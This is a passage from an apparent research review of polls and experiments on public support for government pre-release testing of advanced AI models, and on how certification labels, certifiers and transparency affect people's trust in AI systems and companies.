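| Verasight, June 18–19 | 1,690 adults | Requiring that "independent, third-party evaluators" review the most powerful systems before deployment | 89% support, 11% oppose |
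| Verasight, June 18–19 | The same adults | Federal authority "to block the release of an AI system" found to pose a risk | About 80% support, 20% oppose |

The question about required and voluntary review is the most relevant to current practice because its voluntary option is close to what the US has now. Under that option, companies could let the federal government test their most advanced models before release but wouldn't have to. Only 22% of respondents preferred it. The question doesn't measure what the others think of voluntary access compared with no access. Someone who wants a legal requirement may still see voluntary testing as better than nothing, or may see it as a way for companies to avoid a requirement.

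Several of the sponsors have a position on regulation. Rocco's *Republicans Overwhelmingly Back White House's AI Oversight Proposals* reports that, in the week it released its poll, Americans for Responsible Innovation wrote to the White House to recommend mandatory testing of frontier models. The AI Policy Institute's *New Polling* (2026) presented earlier results alongside a call for AI legislation from the AI Policy Network. In its article, the Institute for Family Studies urged the administration to test for more kinds of harm. Verasight, which sells survey research, sponsored its own poll (Verasight, *Americans want better AI safety guardrails*, 2026).

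A sponsor's views can affect which answers a poll offers. One question for Americans for Responsible Innovation asked Republicans to choose among a safety review like the one for new medicines (50%), government approval before release (41%) and "Neither" (9%). Those who wanted lighter oversight could choose only "Neither". Still, sponsors' preferences can't explain all the support for oversight, because organizations that don't campaign on AI get similar answers. *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026) reported a Fox News poll in which 77% of registered voters called federal action on AI regulation extremely or very urgent. In a Gallup survey, 72% wanted independent experts to conduct safety tests.

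Majorities in both parties support testing, but which party supports it more depends on the question. In the May poll for the Institute for Family Studies, 90% of Trump voters and 79% of Harris voters backed the White House's proposal. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, more Republicans than Democrats favored government testing (65% to 56%), but more Democrats wanted compulsory review (70% to 62%). Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026) reports that 91% of Democrats and 87% of Republicans support independent review. Trump's association with the policy may explain some of this variation. When the Institute for Family Studies asked about testing without mentioning the White House, Trump and Harris voters supported it about equally.

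### How much the wording matters

Support was 82% in the first poll and 59% in the third, while opposition was 4% and 23%. Before answering the third poll's question, voters read that government experts were already working with AI companies to test models for national security risks. They then read supporters' argument that testing would catch serious risks early, and critics' argument that it could give the government too much influence over private companies and slow down American AI. In May, respondents had reacted to a White House proposal to make AI safe, a goal that is hard to oppose in the abstract.

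It is tempting to conclude that hearing the other side costs testing 23 points of support, but the two polls differ in too many ways. One sampled Americans generally and the other likely voters, and the executive order came between them. The AI Policy Institute's own results also argue against so simple an explanation. It put arguments for and against to the same voters on several related proposals, and support varied:

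| Proposal, with arguments for and against | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|
| Government experts test advanced models before release | 59% | 23% |
| Congress makes the US testing body, CAISI, permanent by law | 64% | 17% |
| A formal safety review before release | 65% | 19% |
| A law requiring companies to conduct safety tests before release | 71% | 13% |

The proposal closest to early government access got the least support, although nearly six in ten still favored it, possibly because its wording stressed the government's role and the critics' worry about official influence, while the most popular proposal made companies do the work. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) combines these results with forced choices between two policies and reports support for oversight ranging from 59% to 78% across eight wordings.

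Arguments against a policy don't always reduce support for it by much. The Program for Public Consultation's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a survey of 1,202 adults who read a briefing and the strongest arguments on each side, which experts from both camps had checked. Between 59% and 69% found the arguments against regulation convincing, but 79% still wanted AI programs that make decisions about people's healthcare, loans or jobs to pass a government test before use. Mistakes by these programs could affect respondents directly, so a test of whether a chatbot could help with a cyberattack may seem more remote to them.

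Measured support also depends on which answers a poll offers. Verasight's question about testing had no "unsure" option, so everyone counted as a supporter or an opponent. On three other AI policy questions that did have one, between 33% and 56% of people chose it. Leaving unsure voters out of the AI Policy Institute's question on government testing raises support from 59% to 72% (59 out of 82).

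Only an experiment can isolate the effect of wording, and Verasight ran one on a different subject. It asked a random half of its sample about Senator Bernie Sanders's proposal to transfer half of AI companies' stock to a public fund, and told the other half that the proposal came from "a Senator". Support was 64% with his name and 69% without it. Among Republicans, it was 48% with his name and 59% without it. None of the four pollsters randomly varied the wording of a question on testing. Majority support for testing looks solid, but its size depends heavily on the question.

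### The harms people want tested

American voters want much broader tests than the government conducts. In the poll for the Institute for Family Studies, 88% wanted evaluations for national security and 87% for the well-being of children and families. Majorities also wanted tests for each of the 11 kinds of harm listed in the poll, including harm to mental health, privacy and the elderly.

People readily agree to testing for one more thing when a poll mentions no trade-offs, so these figures are weak evidence of their priorities. A much larger survey comes closer to measuring those. Anthropic (2026) had YouGov ask 51,993 Americans in November and December 2025 about eight areas in which the government might act on AI. Privacy (56%) and child safety (52%) were the only two in which a majority wanted more than a minimal government role. Anthropic proposes mandatory safety testing, but this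 result doesn't obviously support its case, since the testing it already undergoes focuses on other risks.

People also worry about the security risks that the government does test for. In Verasight's survey, 90% of respondents were at least somewhat concerned about AI-assisted cyberattacks on hospitals, power grids and similar targets, and 87% about biological or chemical weapons. The official tests cover these concerns but leave out others that are just as widespread. News of a test could therefore reassure a mother about her son's conversations with a chatbot, even though the evaluators never examined such conversations.

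### Why people who want testing may still distrust AI

People often demand an inspection because they distrust the seller. A used-car buyer is more likely to want a mechanic's report when buying from a dealer with a bad reputation than when buying from a sister. If nearly every buyer wanted a report, that would suggest widespread distrust of dealers.

Many Americans are suspicious of AI companies' motives. When Verasight asked about regulations these companies had proposed, 43% thought the proposals were mainly designed to benefit the companies, 9% thought they were mainly designed to protect the public, 15% saw both motives equally, and 33% were unsure. In Anthropic's survey, only 15% trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used, the lowest figure for any institution listed. People may also be suspicious of a company that volunteers its model for testing.

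In the same Verasight sample, 89% of adults wanted independent review and 55% disagreed that they trusted AI tools to give accurate information. These shares add up to 144%, so at least 44% of adults must have given both answers. They might trust a tool more once someone had reviewed it, or they might want the review and still check the tool's answers.

Supporters of testing may also want it mainly so that the government can stop bad models. Among the Republicans in the poll for Americans for Responsible Innovation, 77% supported federal testing for national security risks and 81% thought the government should be able to delay a dangerous model's release. Someone who values testing because it can block bad models won't necessarily trust the models that pass, especially when the testing body has no power to block any.

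A poll on support for testing doesn't show whether people would trust a model more after it passed. In two hypothetical countries, 89% of adults favor testing and 45% trust AI. In one, news that a model has passed raises trust to 60%. In the other, trust stays at 45% because people there already expect any model on sale to have passed.

### Asking people to predict their own trust

Some surveys have asked directly whether safeguards would make people trust AI more. The largest, by the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG, covered more than 48,000 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025. Respondents rated eight statements that began "I would be more willing to trust an AI system" and ended with a safeguard. An average of 83% agreed with each statement, according to KPMG's *Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (2025).

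Agreement was lowest, at 74%, when an independent third party had assured the system, compared with 86% when people could opt out of having their data used and 84% when somebody monitored the system's accuracy. The list didn't include testing by a government body, so independent assurance was the safeguard most like early access. The gap could mean that an outsider's approval reassures people less than control over their own data, or that "assured by an independent third party" is a vague phrase.

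In Britain, the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute asked a similar question about comfort with AI. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *7 in 10 say laws and regulations would increase their comfort* (2025) reports that 72% of the 3,513 people surveyed said laws and regulations would make them more comfortable with AI, up from 62% in an earlier survey. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Majority of British public support ‘laws and regulations’* describes the option people chose in the earlier survey as laws that "prohibit certain uses of technologies and guide the use of all AI technologies". Such laws go far beyond a voluntary agreement to let officials examine a model. In the later survey, 88% also thought it important that the government or regulators could stop the use of a product that posed a risk of serious harm.

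These questions are closer to the claim about early access than questions about support are, but they ask people to imagine a safeguard that exists and works, then predict how they would react to it. In ordinary life, people would be more likely to see a headline about an agreement with an agency they had never heard of. The questions are also leading, because it is hard to disagree that monitoring a system's accuracy would make one more willing to trust it. Agreement doesn't show how much people would trust the system, since a person whose willingness would rise from 10 to 12 on a 100-point scale can agree as truthfully as one whose willingness would rise from 10 to 80.

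Support for safeguards has grown alongside worry about AI. In the 17 countries that the KPMG researchers had surveyed before, the share of people who would be more willing to trust AI if safeguards were in place rose from 72% in 2022 to 80% in 2024. The University of Melbourne's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge* reports that people became less trusting of AI and more worried about it over the same period. KPMG links the growing importance of safeguards to the growth in perceived risk. In Britain, more people also said that regulation would make them comfortable, while concern rose about all six uses of AI that both surveys covered. Safeguards might still raise trust if they were in place, but a high score on these questions partly measures how worried people are now.

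The KPMG study also has evidence that doesn't depend on forecasts. People who thought existing rules and safeguards were adequate were much more likely to trust AI, with a correlation of 0.67 (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). In the study's statistical model, institutional factors predicted trust far better than expected benefits or perceived risks did. This supports the general idea that trust in AI depends on the institutions around it.

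The model doesn't show that a new safeguard would raise trust. People who already like AI may assume that the rules are adequate, in which case trust comes before their view of the rules. The model's institutional factor also includes confidence in technology companies, governments and others to develop and use AI in the public's interest, which is already a kind of trust. And respondents often judged whether the rules were adequate without knowing what they were.

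### How many people know about the testing

A search found no poll that asks people whether they know that government bodies test AI models before release, which is a serious gap in the evidence. Other surveys suggest awareness is low. In the KPMG study, 83% said they weren't aware of any law, regulation or government policy on AI in their own country. Awareness was 49% in China, and under 17% in the US and most other advanced economies. OpenAI and Anthropic had signed their first agreements with the US institute only a few months before that survey.

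The suspension of Fable 5 was much bigger news than any testing agreement, yet many people knew little about it. A week after the government acted, Verasight asked whether people trusted the government or Anthropic more to determine whether the model was safe, and 56% said they weren't familiar enough with the situation to have an opinion. Only 51% had heard of Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, compared with 90% for ChatGPT. Some of the 56% may have known about the dispute and declined to take sides, so the figure doesn't measure how many people were unaware of it. Still, agreements between developers and a unit of the Commerce Department seem unlikely to be better known.

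The AI Policy Institute told voters what CAISI was, what it tested for and which agreements it had recently reached, then asked whether Congress should make it permanent. Giving this background was sensible, but the 64% who said yes were responding to a description they had just read, so the result doesn't measure how many had already heard of CAISI.

### Trust in AI before and after May 2026

Trust in AI has mostly fallen or stood still in the United States as early government access has spread. If early access were raising trust noticeably, trust might have grown. According to Morning Consult figures in *The AI Trust Report* (Laughlin, 2026), the share of adults who don't trust AI at all rose from 27% in August 2025 to 36% on May 6, 2026. Average net trust in ten leading AI brands (the share who trust a brand minus the share who distrust it) peaked at 12.1 points in October 2025 and fell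 to 8.5 by April 2026. Americans' use of AI kept growing over the same period.

The Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) shows that 59% of respondents had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly in both 2024 and February 2026. Over the same period, the share with low confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI rose from 62% to 67%. That share fell from 70% to 61% among Republicans but rose from 54% to 74% among Democrats. This partisan shift has more to do with who was president than with how anyone tests AI models.

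Morning Consult's brand figures allow a rough comparison between developers with and without government testing agreements. In the year to April 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had agreements with the US government, while Google, Microsoft and xAI had not yet announced theirs. Over that year, Laughlin reports, net trust rose by 1.4 points for Anthropic and fell by 2.2 for OpenAI. Among the other three, it rose by 6 points for Google's Gemini and fell by 0.6 for Microsoft Copilot and 5.5 for xAI. Having an agreement made no visible difference, but five brands are too few to rule out a small effect, and 73% of Americans had no opinion of Anthropic.

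Trust in the same product also varies widely between countries. ChatGPT's net trust was 80 points in Nigeria, 18 in the United States and 11 in Britain, although OpenAI's models had undergone the same American and British tests wherever people used them. The United States and Britain pioneered this testing, yet they are among the less trusting countries. Other influences on trust are evidently much larger than testing, though these figures don't show that testing causes distrust. Attitudes have generally improved outside the English-speaking world. Worldwide, the share of people who see more benefits than drawbacks in AI products rose from 55% in 2024 to 59% in 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026).

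None of these series shows how trust changed after the agreements of May 2026, and we found no survey that measured trust both before and after that month. The nearest substitute is the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which reports two surveys, one from February and March and one from June and July. About 1,300 adults answered each survey, and 1,241 answered both. The questions covered AI's effects and its regulation, but not trust.

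| View | February–March | June–July | Change (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's impact on the US will be negative | 41.9% | 39.5% | −2.4 (−7.2 to +2.4) |
| There has been too little government regulation of AI so far | 65.4% | 67.9% | +2.5 (−2.1 to +7.2) |
| Opposes new data centers in the local area | 48.9% | 60.6% | +11.8 (+6.9 to +16.6) |

Only the change on data centers was statistically significant. It shows that American opinion on AI could move quickly that spring and that the surveys could detect a large change. If the agreements and the executive order had reassured many people, fewer should have said that the government was doing too little to regulate AI. The interval makes a fall of more than about two points unlikely, but a survey of this size can't detect the small effect one would expect if few people had heard the news.

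Even a clear change in trust after May would be hard to attribute to early access. The agreements came on May 5, the executive order on June 2 and the Fable 5 suspension on June 12. The Internet Governance Project's *Colliding AI Governance Narratives* (2026) says the suspension set off a "furious debate" over the review and licensing of AI models. Someone interviewed in late June could have been reacting to any of these events, or to plans for a nearby data center.

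Trust was also falling before the agreements. Morning Consult's average dropped by 3.6 points in the six months to April, or 0.6 a month. At that pace it would have reached 7.3 by June. If the agreements had raised it by a full point, to 8.3, a simple before-and-after comparison would still have shown a decline from April.

Comparing people who had heard of the testing with people who hadn't would avoid the problem of timing, but those who follow AI closely enough to know about the government's tests are likely to be heavy users. In Anthropic's survey, people who used AI every day at work and at home trusted every institution on the list, including AI companies, more than other respondents did. Heavy users would probably have been more trusting even if no government had tested a model.

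## What experiments show about labels, audits and external standards

No published experiment appears to have told a random subset of participants that a developer let a government examine an AI model before release, so nobody knows how much hearing this changes people's trust. The closest evidence is indirect. It comes from experiments on certification labels, which are visible marks indicating that a third party has checked a system against stated criteria, and from an experiment on what makes people trust an AI company.

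Researchers could measure the effect of early access with a simple experiment that describes the same model to three groups of people. The first group would read nothing about testing, the second would read that a government body had examined the model before release, and the third would also read that the model had met the body's criteria. Comparing the first two groups would isolate that effect. None of the studies below had a group that read only about an examination.

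### Studies in which labels raised trust

In a Swiss survey, a certification label raised people's trust in AI systems. *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI* (Scharowski, Benk and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 302 adults whose ages and genders matched the census. Each participant chose one everyday use of AI (recommending music, planning a route or comparing prices) and one high-stakes use (diagnosing an illness, screening job applicants or approving a loan). They rated how much they would trust each system and how willing they would be to use it. Participants then learned about a label and rated the same two systems again, as if both had earned it. On a 100-point scale, average trust rose from 49 to 58 for the high-stakes use and from 67 to 73 for the everyday one. Willingness to use the system rose by about eight points for the high-stakes use and five for the everyday one.

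The label exists outside the experiment, and companies must pass an audit to get it. Independent auditors check a digital service against 35 criteria covering security, data protection, reliability and fair treatment of users, and an independent committee reviews their report. The company must fix any faults found before it can display the label, which lasts three years and involves two audits in that time. Even so, only 55% of participants agreed that the label addressed their concerns about AI. In interviews with 12 other people, some said the label could encourage blind trust because it didn't show how often a system was right.

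The survey probably overstates the label's effect because everyone rated the systems twice and no comparison group rated them twice without seeing the label. Between the two ratings, the researchers asked whether a label would make participants more likely to accept an AI's decision, and 71% said it would. Participants who had just said yes would have looked inconsistent if they then left their ratings unchanged. The foundation that issues the label contributed 2,500 Swiss francs toward recruiting participants, but the researchers designed and analyzed the study independently.

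De Almeida, Glaum and colleagues (2026) avoided the problem of repeated ratings in *Beyond Black Boxes* by showing the label to some people and not to others. In their first two experiments, participants imagined applying for a job at a company that used a fictional AI system, MyJob, to decide whom to interview. Most of them were young, and the researchers had recruited them through social media and direct messages. Some saw a "trustworthy AI" label and an explanation of it, and others saw no label. Experiment 2 added a fuller label listing the seven requirements for trustworthy AI from the European Commission's expert group.

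Experiment 3 used a much better sample of 846 people, mostly living in Britain and roughly representative of its population in age, gender and ethnicity. The experiment included everyday systems as well as high-stakes ones. In all three experiments, participants rated the system from 1 to 7 on its competence, its care and integrity, and their intention to use it. The table shows how much higher the average ratings were with a label than without one.

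| Experiment | People | Label | Competence | Care and integrity | Intention to use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 128 | Simple | +0.95 | +0.84 | +1.10 |
| 2 | 232 | Simple | +2.06 | +1.53 | +2.21 |
| 2 | 232 | With seven requirements | +2.63 | +1.97 | +2.46 |
| 3 | 846 | With seven requirements | +0.79 | +0.94 | +0.64 |

The label helped in every experiment, but the size of its effect varied. The same simple label on the same imaginary system had roughly twice the effect in experiment 2 as in experiment 1, although the participants were similar. In experiment 3, the fuller label raised perceived competence by less than a third as much as in experiment 2. The figures from experiment 3 are the safest to rely on because of its sample. A gain of 0.79 on its scale is equivalent to 13 points on a 100-point scale, somewhat more than the gain in the Swiss survey.

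Even the figures from experiment 3 may overstate a label's effect in ordinary life. De Almeida and colleagues told all participants in that experiment that some AI systems had a certification label, and told those who saw an unlabeled system that it had not received one. The difference between the two groups could therefore combine a gain from having the label with a loss from lacking it. In all three experiments, the researchers concluded from statistical models that higher trust explained the higher intention to use the system. But participants never used a system, and they reported trust and intention in the same sitting, so the models can't establish that trust came first.

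A label can also lower trust if it reports a bad result. Pfeuffer (2026), in *The Impact of AI Trustworthiness Labels on the Perception of AI Products*, showed 100 people in Germany and Austria pictures of imaginary smart fridges and voice assistants. Some products had a traffic-light label, with red for low trustworthiness, yellow for intermediate and green for high. Trust, acceptance and intention to use rose with the level on the label, and participants said they would pay more for products with better labels. Advertising slogans made no difference to trust. However, each participant saw every color, so they could easily guess the purpose of the study.

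Pfeuffer also asked participants to rate the made-up brands behind the products, and found that the labels did not affect these ratings. This matters for early access because developers present it as a sign of their responsibility, and people could credit a product for a good result without thinking better of the company that made it. The finding is weak, though, because participants saw each brand's logo only once, among 16, and may not have remembered which label went with it.

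### Studies that found little or no effect

*In seal we trust?* (Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2024) found that seals generally did not affect people's trust in an AI system, except among those who trusted the institution that issued the seal. The study was preregistered, which makes it harder to select favorable results afterward. Of everything a seal could certify, participants most wanted verification of the AI system, but they understood verification seals least. Government testing before release is also a form of verification, so people may want it without knowing what to conclude from it.

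OwnYourAI's *Explained or Certified?*, a summary of research with 436 participants, also reports that AI seals had no effect on trust, although explaining how the AI worked helped people understand it. A company's summary deserves less weight than the research itself, but it suggests that the null finding on seals was not due to chance.

An experiment on cars offers only limited evidence about certification. In *The impact of labeling automotive AI as "trustworthy" or "reliable"*, Dorsch and Deroy (2024) randomly assigned 478 people recruited online to read about guidelines for either "trustworthy AI" or "reliable AI". Participants then considered AI that helps drivers plan, park and steer, and rated how accountable and blameworthy it was and how confident they would be driving or learning to drive with it. On a five-point scale, the two groups' average answers to these four questions differed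 by less than a tenth of a point.

Eight further questions covered acceptance of the technology. The word "trustworthy" led people to rate the AI as easier to use and more benevolent, but it didn't significantly change answers to the other six, including those on general trust and intention to use. Both differences could be real, but if the word had no effect, eight independent tests at the usual 5% threshold would still produce at least one false positive about a third of the time.

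Dorsch and Deroy had no group that saw neither word, so the experiment would have found no difference even if both words had raised trust by the same amount. Participants also were not told that a third party had checked the cars. The results therefore show that two positive adjectives have much the same effect, but not whether a certificate is better than none.

### Standards compared with openness

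Labels describe products, so they are an imperfect guide to how people judge developers. *Transparency and Public Communication Foster Trust in AI Companies* (Prissé, Mussagulova and Ho, 2025) reports a vignette experiment on trust in the companies themselves. Participants read short descriptions of imaginary companies that varied in five features, each with three possible levels, which gave 243 different descriptions. In February 2024, 600 people in Singapore each graded 40 of these by how much they trusted the company. The researchers treated each person's first 13 grades as practice and analyzed the other 27, for a total of 16,200.

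A company with the lowest level of every feature received a grade of about 2.9. The table shows how much a higher level of each feature added to that grade.

| Feature | Lowest level | Middle level | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency | No explanation of how its AI works | Selective explanations: +0.87 | Full explanations: +1.82 |
| Benevolence | No vision of benefits for society; ignores customers' feedback | Vision of benefits, but ignores feedback: +0.69 | Vision of benefits and uses feedback: +1.52 |
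| Standards | Follows internal standards | Follows national industry standards: +0.47 | Follows international industry standards: +0.62 |
| Training data | Small amount from public sources | Large amount from public sources: +0.43 | Small amount designed for the task: +0.02 |
| Reliability | Works in standard environments | Also works in some complex environments: +0.12 | Also works in many complex environments: +0.14 |

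Transparency and benevolence mattered most. National standards raised trust only about a quarter as much as full explanations did, and making the standards international added 0.15. Participants apparently cared much more that an outside body had set the standards than whether that body was national or international. When they chose between a company that gave full explanations and one that followed international standards, 63% placed more trust in the company that gave full explanations.

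The experiment did not cover certification or government regulation, the features closest to early access. Prissé and colleagues considered including both, but left them out because experts had advised them that these ideas still lacked practical meaning. They did include adherence to standards, but the descriptions only stated that a company adhered to its standards, without any testing or check by an evaluator.

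Whether the transparency result favors early access depends on who participants thought would receive the company's explanations, which the descriptions didn't specify. Prissé and colleagues chose this feature because they thought ordinary people would care more about whether an authority understood and validated the technology than about understanding it themselves. If participants also had an authority in mind, the result supports giving government evaluators access. If they imagined a company explaining itself to the public, the result counts against an arrangement in which officials keep most of the findings private. Settling this would require an experiment that varied the audience for the explanations.

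The size of these effects also depends on the format. Participants saw all five features together, 40 times, and could easily notice what changed. News readers rarely get a list of a company's strengths and weaknesses. The researchers recruited through Telegram groups for experimental participants and thought their sample probably had a higher share of students than the general population, so the results may not apply even to Singapore as a whole.

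### Why the results differ

The label in the Swiss survey seems to have worked about equally well for high-stakes and everyday uses, which counts against the proposed explanation that labels matter more when a mistake would do more harm. Trust rose more for medical diagnosis, hiring and loans than for music, routes and prices, but trust in the everyday uses started higher and had less room to rise. The label closed 18% of the gap between the starting level and 100 for high-stakes uses, and 20% for everyday ones.

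Experiment 3 by de Almeida and colleagues supports that interpretation. It randomly assigned people to systems that either evaluate job and university applications or recommend music and television series. Participants considered the application decisions much more consequential, but the label's effect on trust did not differ significantly between the groups. Higher stakes also can't explain the null result for cars, since a steering error can be fatal.

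How much people initially trust a system may matter more. Fischer, van der Staay and colleagues (2025) report in *Bridging the Communication Gap* that the researchers behind the seal study explained their null result with a "trust tipping point" theory. It holds that labels do most for systems that seem moderately trustworthy and less for those that people already trust or distrust strongly. This fits experiment 3, in which people without a label gave the system a middling 4.3 out of 7 for competence. It also fits the hiring system in the Swiss survey, where willingness to use rose from 36 to 64 points. But the researchers proposed the theory after seeing their results, so it still needs to be tested separately.

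People also have to understand a label before it can inform them. The Swiss researchers and de Almeida and colleagues both explained their labels just before asking for ratings, so participants understood them better than most shoppers would. People may become more familiar with a label over time. Fischer and colleagues note that one research team found no effect of trust labels in online shopping but reported years later that they were highly effective. Growing familiarity could explain the change, though online shops and their customers had changed too. Familiarity might also weaken a label's effect if people pay attention to it when it is new and stop noticing it once it is everywhere.

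A difference is easier to notice when people see both versions. The Swiss participants rated each system without a label and then with one, and Pfeuffer's participants saw products with every type of label and with none. Outside an experiment, people usually see only one version of a product. Seeing both versions can't fully explain the strong responses, however, because participants in experiments 1 and 2 by de Almeida and colleagues saw only one version and still responded strongly.

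Participants may also have given the answers they thought the researchers wanted. This risk was highest in the Swiss survey because of the question it asked between ratings. Even when people aren't trying to please anyone, their ratings can reflect little more than what they have just read. Someone who learns that experts have found MyJob trustworthy, and knows almost nothing else about it, will naturally rate it as more trustworthy, but might still hesitate to let a real system screen a real application.

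In the earlier experiment with ten simulated AI systems, which paid people for correct answers, accuracy scores led people to choose better systems but not to use AI more often. Hypothetical ratings may therefore exaggerate how much a label would increase use. Still, a label that people understand and that reports a good result probably raises the trust they express. A reasonable estimate of the gain in experiments like these is about ten points out of 100, and the effect in ordinary life is likely to be smaller.

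### Lower trust in systems without a label

A label can also reduce trust in products that don't have one. In experiment 3, every participant rated two systems that did similar work. For some participants, one of the two had a label, and for others neither did. Participants who saw a labeled system rated the unlabeled one 0.30 lower for competence than those who saw no labels, and were 0.29 less inclined to use it. Each difference is equivalent to about five points on a 100-point scale. They also rated the unlabeled system slightly lower for care and integrity, but not significantly so.

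This result is less certain because it is unclear when participants saw the label. De Almeida and colleagues say that people saw the labeled system first, but also that half of the participants saw the products in the reverse order. If the label moved with the product, half of the participants judged the unlabeled system before they had seen a label, and the average would understate the effect on those who saw the label first. The researchers tested for order effects and found none.

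This spillover could lower trust in AI overall. Suppose a label raises perceived competence by 0.79 for systems that have it and lowers it by 0.30 for systems that don't, as in experiment 3. If 10% of the systems on the market have the label, average perceived competence falls by about 0.19. The average rises only if more than about 28% are labeled. Two imaginary systems are a poor model of a market, so the 28% threshold means little. But a study that measured trust only in labeled systems would miss the loss of trust in unlabeled ones.

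However, people don't necessarily assume the worst about an unlabeled product. Pfeuffer's participants trusted products without a label about as much as those with a yellow one. They seem to have assumed that an unlabeled product was average, so a red label would lower their trust and a green one would raise it. Without a label, they would trust bad products too much and good ones too little.

Scharowski and colleagues point out that when a label is voluntary, people can't tell whether a system without it failed an audit or never had one. Early access creates even more uncertainty, because testing can also happen unannounced. If the public rewards large developers for their agreements, a small laboratory that officials never invited could lose trust without having done anything wrong.

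### What a label reports and early access does not

In these studies, every label that raised trust indicated that a system had met certain criteria, or had met them to a high degree. An announcement of early access indicates only that a government body examined a model, not that the result was good. Some people may still assume that a model on sale must have passed, in which case early access could work like a label. It is unknown how many people would assume this.

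The experiments differ from early access in other ways too:

| | Label experiments | Early government access |
|---|---|---|
| Subject of the check | Matters such as data protection, reliability and fairness | Mainly risks to national security |
| Where people learn of it | Beside the product, usually with an explanation | In the news, if at all |
| Type of system | Usually one with a single job, such as screening applicants | A general-purpose model |
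| Version that evaluators examine | The product or service that people would use | Often a model with reduced safeguards |
| After a bad result | No label, or a red one | The developer can still release the model |

Most of these differences suggest that early access would raise trust less than a label does. People see a label beside a product just as they decide whether to use it, but they may read about a testing agreement months earlier and forget it. A label for a hiring system also covers something a job applicant might want to know, which tests for national security risks don't.

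The certification labels mentioned reassuring qualities, such as security and reliability, and none drew attention to a threat. Announcements of government testing mention dangers, such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons, so the label experiments don't show whether such announcements would reassure or alarm people on balance.

Labels also contain claims that people can dispute. Fischer and colleagues showed prototype labels to 16 people who work in or study technical fields. The labels summarized properties of AI models, such as energy use and predictive quality. One participant called the label "Very consumer-friendly, if what it says is true". A skeptic could ask for the measurements behind such a label and use them to show any errors. An announcement that evaluators examined a model gives a skeptic much less to check, because it can be accurate even if the model has serious faults.

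If early access has a smaller effect than a label, researchers will need a larger experiment to detect it. Trust ratings in the Swiss survey varied widely, with a standard deviation of 31 points for high-stakes uses. With that much variation, an experiment needs about 600 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting a five-point difference. The three-group experiment described above would therefore need about 1,800 participants, roughly twice as many as the largest of the label experiments.

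## Why it matters who does the testing

An evaluator can give a developer only as much credibility as it has itself. Suppose 80 of every 100 models are sound and 20 have a serious fault. A strict evaluator passes 95% of the sound models and 20% of the faulty ones, so a model that passes has a 95% chance of being sound. A lax evaluator passes the same share of sound models but 80% of the faulty ones, so its pass raises the chance only from 80% to 83%. Someone who can't tell which kind of evaluator did the testing, and thinks the two equally likely, should put the chance at 88% after a pass. Even unfounded doubts about a strict evaluator therefore reduce the confidence people can take from its results.

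The trust-seal experiment by Wischnewski and colleagues fits this reasoning. It found no general effect, but trust in the AI system rose among participants who trusted the institution behind the seal. The researchers didn't assign that trust at random, and people who trust institutions may also be more likely to trust AI, so the issuer's reputation may not explain the whole difference.

Opposite reactions can also average out to zero. About two-thirds of Americans in Pew's survey had little or no confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI. In a hypothetical case, news of a government test might lower trust by four points among them and raise it by eight among the other third. The average would barely change, so a poll that reported only the average would miss both effects.

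### Experiments that varied the certifier

People seem to pay more attention to who certifies an AI system than to what the certificate covers. *How to Certify AI* (Kahdan, Stead and Salge, 2024) reports two conjoint experiments, in which people judge options whose features vary at random, from a study of 203 participants in Germany. The certifying organization had the largest effect on how trustworthy participants found the AI. The criteria and frequency of certification mattered moderately, and a company's code of conduct or self-certification hardly mattered.

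It makes sense to rely on the certifier's name when the criteria are too technical to judge, but the criteria determine what a certificate means. If people look mainly at the name, a respected body's certificate could lead them to trust a model's medical advice even though the body tested only whether the model helps with cyberattacks.

Blösser and Weihrauch (2024), in *A consumer perspective of AI certification*, compared four certifiers. They recruited a sample of 404 people in Britain, representative by age, gender and ethnicity. Each participant considered one certifier and eight uses of AI, such as allocating social housing, reading medical scans, predicting crime and pricing insurance. All participants read that the certifier would test the AI against the same international standards, then rated how much they approved of that certifier doing the testing.

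| Certifier | Average approval (1 to 7) |
|---|---|
| Government | 4.79 |
| Non-governmental organization | 4.47 |
| Commercial third party | 4.19 |
| The company itself, by declaring that it meets a standard | 4.17 |

The government led each of the two for-profit options by the equivalent of about ten points on a 100-point scale, a statistically significant difference. Its lead over non-governmental organizations was not significant. With about 100 people per group, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of roughly 0.6 points or more on its original scale, so whether people prefer a government to a non-governmental organization remains open. Blösser and Weihrauch chose Britain partly because trust in government was low there, which makes the government's first place more impressive.

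Participants favored the government over for-profit certifiers for uses of AI in health and safety, but not for social benefits or finance. Blösser and Weihrauch suggest that people may credit the government with expertise in the fields it already regulates. Testing whether an AI system can help someone make biological weapons or attack hospitals is closer to health and safety than to finance, so this result is mildly encouraging for government evaluators.

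Participants, however, approved of outside commercial certifiers about as much as of companies that certified themselves. Participants may not have understood the difference, as Blösser and Weihrauch acknowledge, or they may have assumed that anyone who makes money from certification will please the customer.

The experiment measured approval of the certifier, and people can approve of the government as an inspector without trusting the systems it inspects. It also left out universities, which may partly explain why the government came first in Britain. Blösser and Weihrauch cite an earlier survey of 6,054 people in five countries, by KPMG and the University of Queensland, in which universities and other research bodies were the most trusted to develop and govern AI, while governments were among the least trusted.

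### Governments for the rules, experts for the tests

A much larger experiment shows how public preferences differ between countries, although it concerns who writes the rules rather than who runs the tests. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 people in seven countries in December 2025. Each person compared nine pairs of imaginary proposals for regulating AI in the workplace, policing or warfare. The proposals varied in whether they aimed for people's safety or technological innovation, whether government authorities or technology firms wrote them, and whether they applied nationally or internationally.

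Proposals that put safety first won about 56% of the time, against 44% for those that put innovation first, a gap of 12 percentage points. Government authorship made a difference of only roughly three points. People evidently cared more about what regulation was for than about who wrote it. The pattern varied between countries.

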